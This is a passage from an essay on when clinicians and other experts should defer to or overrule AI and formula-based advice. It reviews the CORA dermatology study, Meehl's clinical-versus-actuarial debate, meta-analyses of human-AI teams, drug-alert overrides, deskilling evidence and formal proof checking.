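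In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 doctors, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, on 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

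Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Only CORA was right | Doctor switched to CORA's answer | Only the doctor was right | Doctor kept her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 121 | 93 (77%) | 23 | 8 (35%) |
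| None supported CORA | 50 | 17 (34%) | 25 | 23 (92%) |

Doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to look at the basis of the advice they get, and these doctors did, but it often misled them. They had some reason to trust the citations, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the doctors found a supporting source and 65.8% of the others.

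The researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Some doctors may have decided that CORA was right and then read its sources generously. The wrong answers that appeared to be supported may also have been on harder questions. Even so, a citation can be genuine and relevant without settling the question, and a doctor who reads only the passage the model cited won't see the evidence it left out.

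### Overruling a model that is usually right

In many tests, models are now more accurate than the doctors who are supposed to check them. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that one system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. If a doctor knows that the model is right more often than she is, it is unclear whether she should ever overrule it.

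The CORA study somewhat supports the view that she shouldn't. Its counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. A doctor who always accepted its answer would therefore have done better than the doctors who used their judgement, who were right 82.6% of the time.

Only CORA was right in 171 cases and only the doctor in 48, so when just one of them was right, the odds were about 3.6 to 1 in CORA's favour. For her own answer to be more likely to be right, the doctor needed evidence for it with a likelihood ratio above 3.6. The lack of a supporting citation had a ratio of only about 1.8, since it occurred in 52% of the cases where only the doctor was right and 29% of those where only CORA was. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases in these two groups that lacked a supporting citation, but doctors switched to its answer in only 17 of those 50.

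On this view, a doctor's feeling that the model is wrong is only one piece of evidence, and usually a weak one. The Kenyan reviewers thought poorly of how officers responded to red alerts, which also supports this view.

The first argument for letting doctors overrule the model is that these tests leave out what a doctor can learn by seeing the patient. CORA and the doctors read the same short question, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and notice that he is confused or frightened. Suppose the model recommends penicillin, and the patient mentions that it once made his throat swell. If nobody has recorded this in his notes, the model's advice doesn't account for it, and the doctor is right to overrule that advice however accurate the model usually is. Goh and colleagues warned against using models without a doctor's oversight partly because clinicians had already collected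 and summarised the facts in the study's cases.

A model's lead on difficult written cases may also shrink in ordinary practice. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a system called AMIE questioned real patients by text chat in a primary care clinic. Its lists of possible diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to the doctors', although it could not see the patients' records.

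Deferring to the model would also do nothing to correct its most common type of serious error, omission. Wu and colleagues found that following a system's advice exactly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and that more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who only accepts or rejects the model's suggestions won't notice a missing test. She has to think about the case herself, which she may find harder if years of deferring have weakened her skills. However, the study doesn't support ignoring the models either, since doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

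It seems better for doctors to keep the power to overrule a model but use it mainly when they can name a reason, such as a fact the model didn't have or a source it misread. A pilot with a TCAS instruction almost never has such a fact, or the time to look for one, but a doctor often has both. If she only has a different opinion, the model is probably more likely to be right than she is.

A doctor who disagrees with a language model doesn't always have to choose between the two answers. If the model suggests meningitis and she suspects flu, she can examine the patient again, order a test or phone a colleague. Checking further may be the right decision even if she is correct in nine out of ten such disagreements, because a missed case of meningitis can do far more harm than nine unnecessary tests.

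## What pooled studies show about people and machines together

Before anyone had built an expert system, psychologists were arguing about when an expert should overrule a calculation. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published a book on whether formulas or trained clinicians better predict what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. Since then, researchers have pooled hundreds of studies that compare experts with formulas, people using AI with people alone or AI alone, and clinics with and without computer advice. Pooling makes a result less dependent on chance in one small experiment, though the average may not hold for a particular task.

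### Formulas against experts

Meehl's question covered cases where the expert and the formula have the same facts and there are only a few possible outcomes. The formula can be very simple. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one that the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess chose 21 facts about each prisoner, such as whether he had ever held a job, and gave a point for each favourable one. He predicted that men with at least ten points would comply with parole, then compared his predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists.

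| Who predicted | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

Adding up points did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

Later studies mostly agree. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Recht, the formula was clearly better in 46% of their 136 comparisons, about equal to the expert in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. A 2006 analysis of 48 predictions found a similar split of 52%, 38% and 10%.

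One reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, and experts often don't. Another is that experts try to spot exceptions that can't be identified from the facts. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 70 of them will keep to their parole. A formula that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who knows that about 30 will fail might try to pick them out. But because the records are identical, he can expect to be right in only 49 of the 70 cases where he predicts success and 9 of the 30 where he predicts failure, a total of 58.

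Recht argues that the formula therefore wins almost by definition. If people and formulas are both scored on average accuracy, the best prediction for any group of identical records depends only on how often each outcome occurs in that group, and counting past cases is the obvious way to estimate that. This seems right, but only if the past cases are numerous enough and similar enough to the new ones. The Leeds program's counts, for example, led to errors in other hospitals. Recht adds that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they lose their value within years.

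Meehl also described an exception. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor has a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare to appear in the data on his past Fridays, but it will keep him at home. The unrecorded penicillin allergy in the previous section is the same kind of fact.

But experts can mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. Suppose a formula is right in 90% of cases, and an expert overrules it in ten yes-or-no predictions. Two of the ten are real exceptions. In the other eight the expert has only a hunch, and the formula is right in about seven. Overruling it therefore corrects about three errors and introduces about seven. Meehl proposed recording the cases that experts call exceptions and counting how often the experts are right. For yes-or-no predictions, overruling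 helps only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of those cases.

Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and sometimes for turning what they saw in a patient into facts a formula could use, and he did not want to replace them. The studies he started tested the expert and the formula separately.

### People combined with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

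They measured each difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. AI agents did most of the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers.

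| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. For a hospital that must have a doctor make the decision, the first row is the relevant one. If the hospital could legally and safely leave the decision to the program, the second row is relevant too. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI is more accurate, people can improve just by always accepting its answer. A gain over people alone therefore doesn't show that the person contributed anything.

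The second row probably makes combinations look slightly worse than they are. When a person and a program are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the combination is then compared with that lucky score. The 2026 figure in that row comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The loss also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no clear effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

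In the 2024 analysis, combinations lost 0.27 on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing text or making images. The gain rested on only 34 comparisons, so it could have been due to chance (−0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then had to choose.

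It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two very different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
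| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. Someone who can tell a real review from a fake only 55% of the time does barely better than chance, so they have little basis for rejecting the AI's answer. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel review task, and the average loss could grow even if people use AI no worse than before.

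A re-analysis of the 2024 studies suggests that some of the loss comes from how researchers ran them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. AI explanations were associated with a clear loss when participants got no feedback of this kind (−0.31) and a possible gain when they did (0.3, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain this result. But a benefit from feedback would make sense, because geologists find it hard to judge a program without it.

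### What a joint gain requires

A person and a program do better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes and the person chooses well between their answers. The table shows two invented sets of 100 cases. In both, the person alone is right in 80 cases and the program alone in 85.

| | Mostly different mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 78 |
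| Only the program right | 17 | 7 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 13 |
| Score if the person always picks the right answer | 97 | 87 |
| Score if the person picks the right answer in 70% of these disagreements | 88 | 84 |

When the person and the program make mostly different mistakes, exactly one of them is right in 29 cases. The person must choose correctly in more than 17 of these, or 59%, to beat the program alone. When they make mostly the same mistakes, there are only nine such cases, and the person must choose correctly in more than seven, or 78%. The same skill at choosing therefore produces a gain in the first column and a small loss in the second.

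The doctors who used CORA, the dermatology system in the previous section, faced odds like those in the second column. To be more accurate than CORA, they had to choose correctly in more than 78% of the cases where only the doctor or only CORA was right. They did so in 64%.

People and programs often make different mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image-recognition programs label 4,800 images, some blurred by noise. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's judgements and a program's, compared with about 0.7 between two people's. Mathematically combining a person's judgements with a program's was often more accurate than combining those of two people or two programs. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar result for groups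 of doctors and language models, based on more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases.

But a joint gain can't be taken for granted. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that on several forecasting benchmarks, current models' errors don't differ from people's in the way such a gain requires, and that prompting the models to err differently helped little.

Choosing well is even harder. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) re-analysed experiments in which 1,621 people received AI advice but could not reply to it. The participants achieved only 21–38% of the gain that perfect choices would have given them. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone.

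*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining a person's and a machine's probabilities on yes-or-no questions will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it almost always defers to the same one. The proof assumes that both are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. One arrangement that does offer a guarantee is for one party to correct only the other's obvious errors, which is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs.

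These limits apply when the person has two finished answers to choose from. In conversation, the person and the model may reach an answer that neither had at first. Riedl and Weidmann also studied 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a language model. Alone, people got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and even Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 39%, raised it by about 16 points. People also improved on questions the model could not solve alone. They always worked alone first, but a check with additional data suggested that practice did not explain the gain.

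This result is much better than that of the UK trial of medical advice, where people talking to a model did no better than those using their usual sources. A list of possible answers may have made it easier to recognise a good suggestion. The benefit of conversation for doctors is also uncertain. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians using language models and found that clinicians working with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

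### Computer advice in hospitals and clinics

Most of these experiments used test questions, but trials of decision support in medicine measure what happens to real patients, usually when a reminder or warning appears in their electronic record. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients. The share of patients who received the recommended care rose by 5.8 percentage points (4.0 to 7.6), or about one extra patient in 17. The results varied enormously, with improvements of 10 to 62 points in the most successful quarter of trials.

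The effect on patients' health was much smaller. In the 30 trials that measured it, the share of patients who reached a target such as controlled blood pressure rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Moja, Kwag and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of Computerized Decision Support Systems Linked to Electronic Health Records*, found no clear effect on deaths across 16 trials, but some evidence of less illness.

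A useful reminder can easily have an effect too small for a trial to detect. Suppose a drug prevents one heart attack for every 50 people who take it, and a reminder leads doctors to prescribe it to an extra 58 patients in every 1,000. The reminder then prevents about one heart attack per 1,000 patients. It may well be worth having, since it costs little once installed, but confirming the effect would take a very large trial.

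Clinicians also dismiss most of the warnings they see. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues checked whether such overrides were justified. Doctors had overridden 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

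Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital with these results should probably make the allergy alert appear less often and find out why doctors are ignoring the kidney alert, but it couldn't tell the two apart from override rates alone. Doctors may be ignoring the kidney alert partly because they see needless allergy alerts.

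### Skill loss

The pooled studies mostly measure how people perform while they have the aid. They provide little evidence about skill loss, where people perform worse unaided after working with an aid for some time. Recht warns that people who spend too much time deferring to rules will lose their expertise, but he offers no measurements.

The best-known evidence comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they continued to do some without AI.

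| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors had become less attentive without the AI's prompts.

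However, this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The last row of the table is some evidence of this, because doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Skill loss could explain that too, but only if it outweighed the AI's help. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to form a habit of waiting for the machine to point something out. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout, then test everyone unaided.

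Pilots seem to lose mental skills more readily than manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and working out what to do next. If this holds in other fields, people's ability to notice that an aid is wrong may decline sooner than their ability to do the physical work.

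Beginners face a different risk, since an aid may prevent them from acquiring the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems but scored 17% lower on a later exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. This evidence is more convincing than the Polish result because the researchers randomly assigned classes to the conditions, although it concerns students rather than experts.

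### When a program can check the argument

Mathematics has a partial solution to knowing when to trust a machine's reasoning. In a proof checker such as Lean, people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. A person can then confirm that a long proof is valid with little effort and without following it, however clever or fluent the argument is. They still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

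In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the Lean proof. The problem concerns factorials, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. The question is roughly whether *a*!*b*! can divide *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! for infinitely many choices of *a*, *b* and *n* when *a* + *b* is larger than *n* by a certain margin. If *a* is allowed to equal *n*, the answer is trivial, because both expressions become *n*!*b*!. The theorem the AI proved rules this out by requiring *a* and *b* to be smaller than *n* by a fixed proportion. If someone had left that condition out of the formal statement, Lean would have accepted a one-line proof of the trivial case, and only a person who understood the question could have seen that it was still unanswered.
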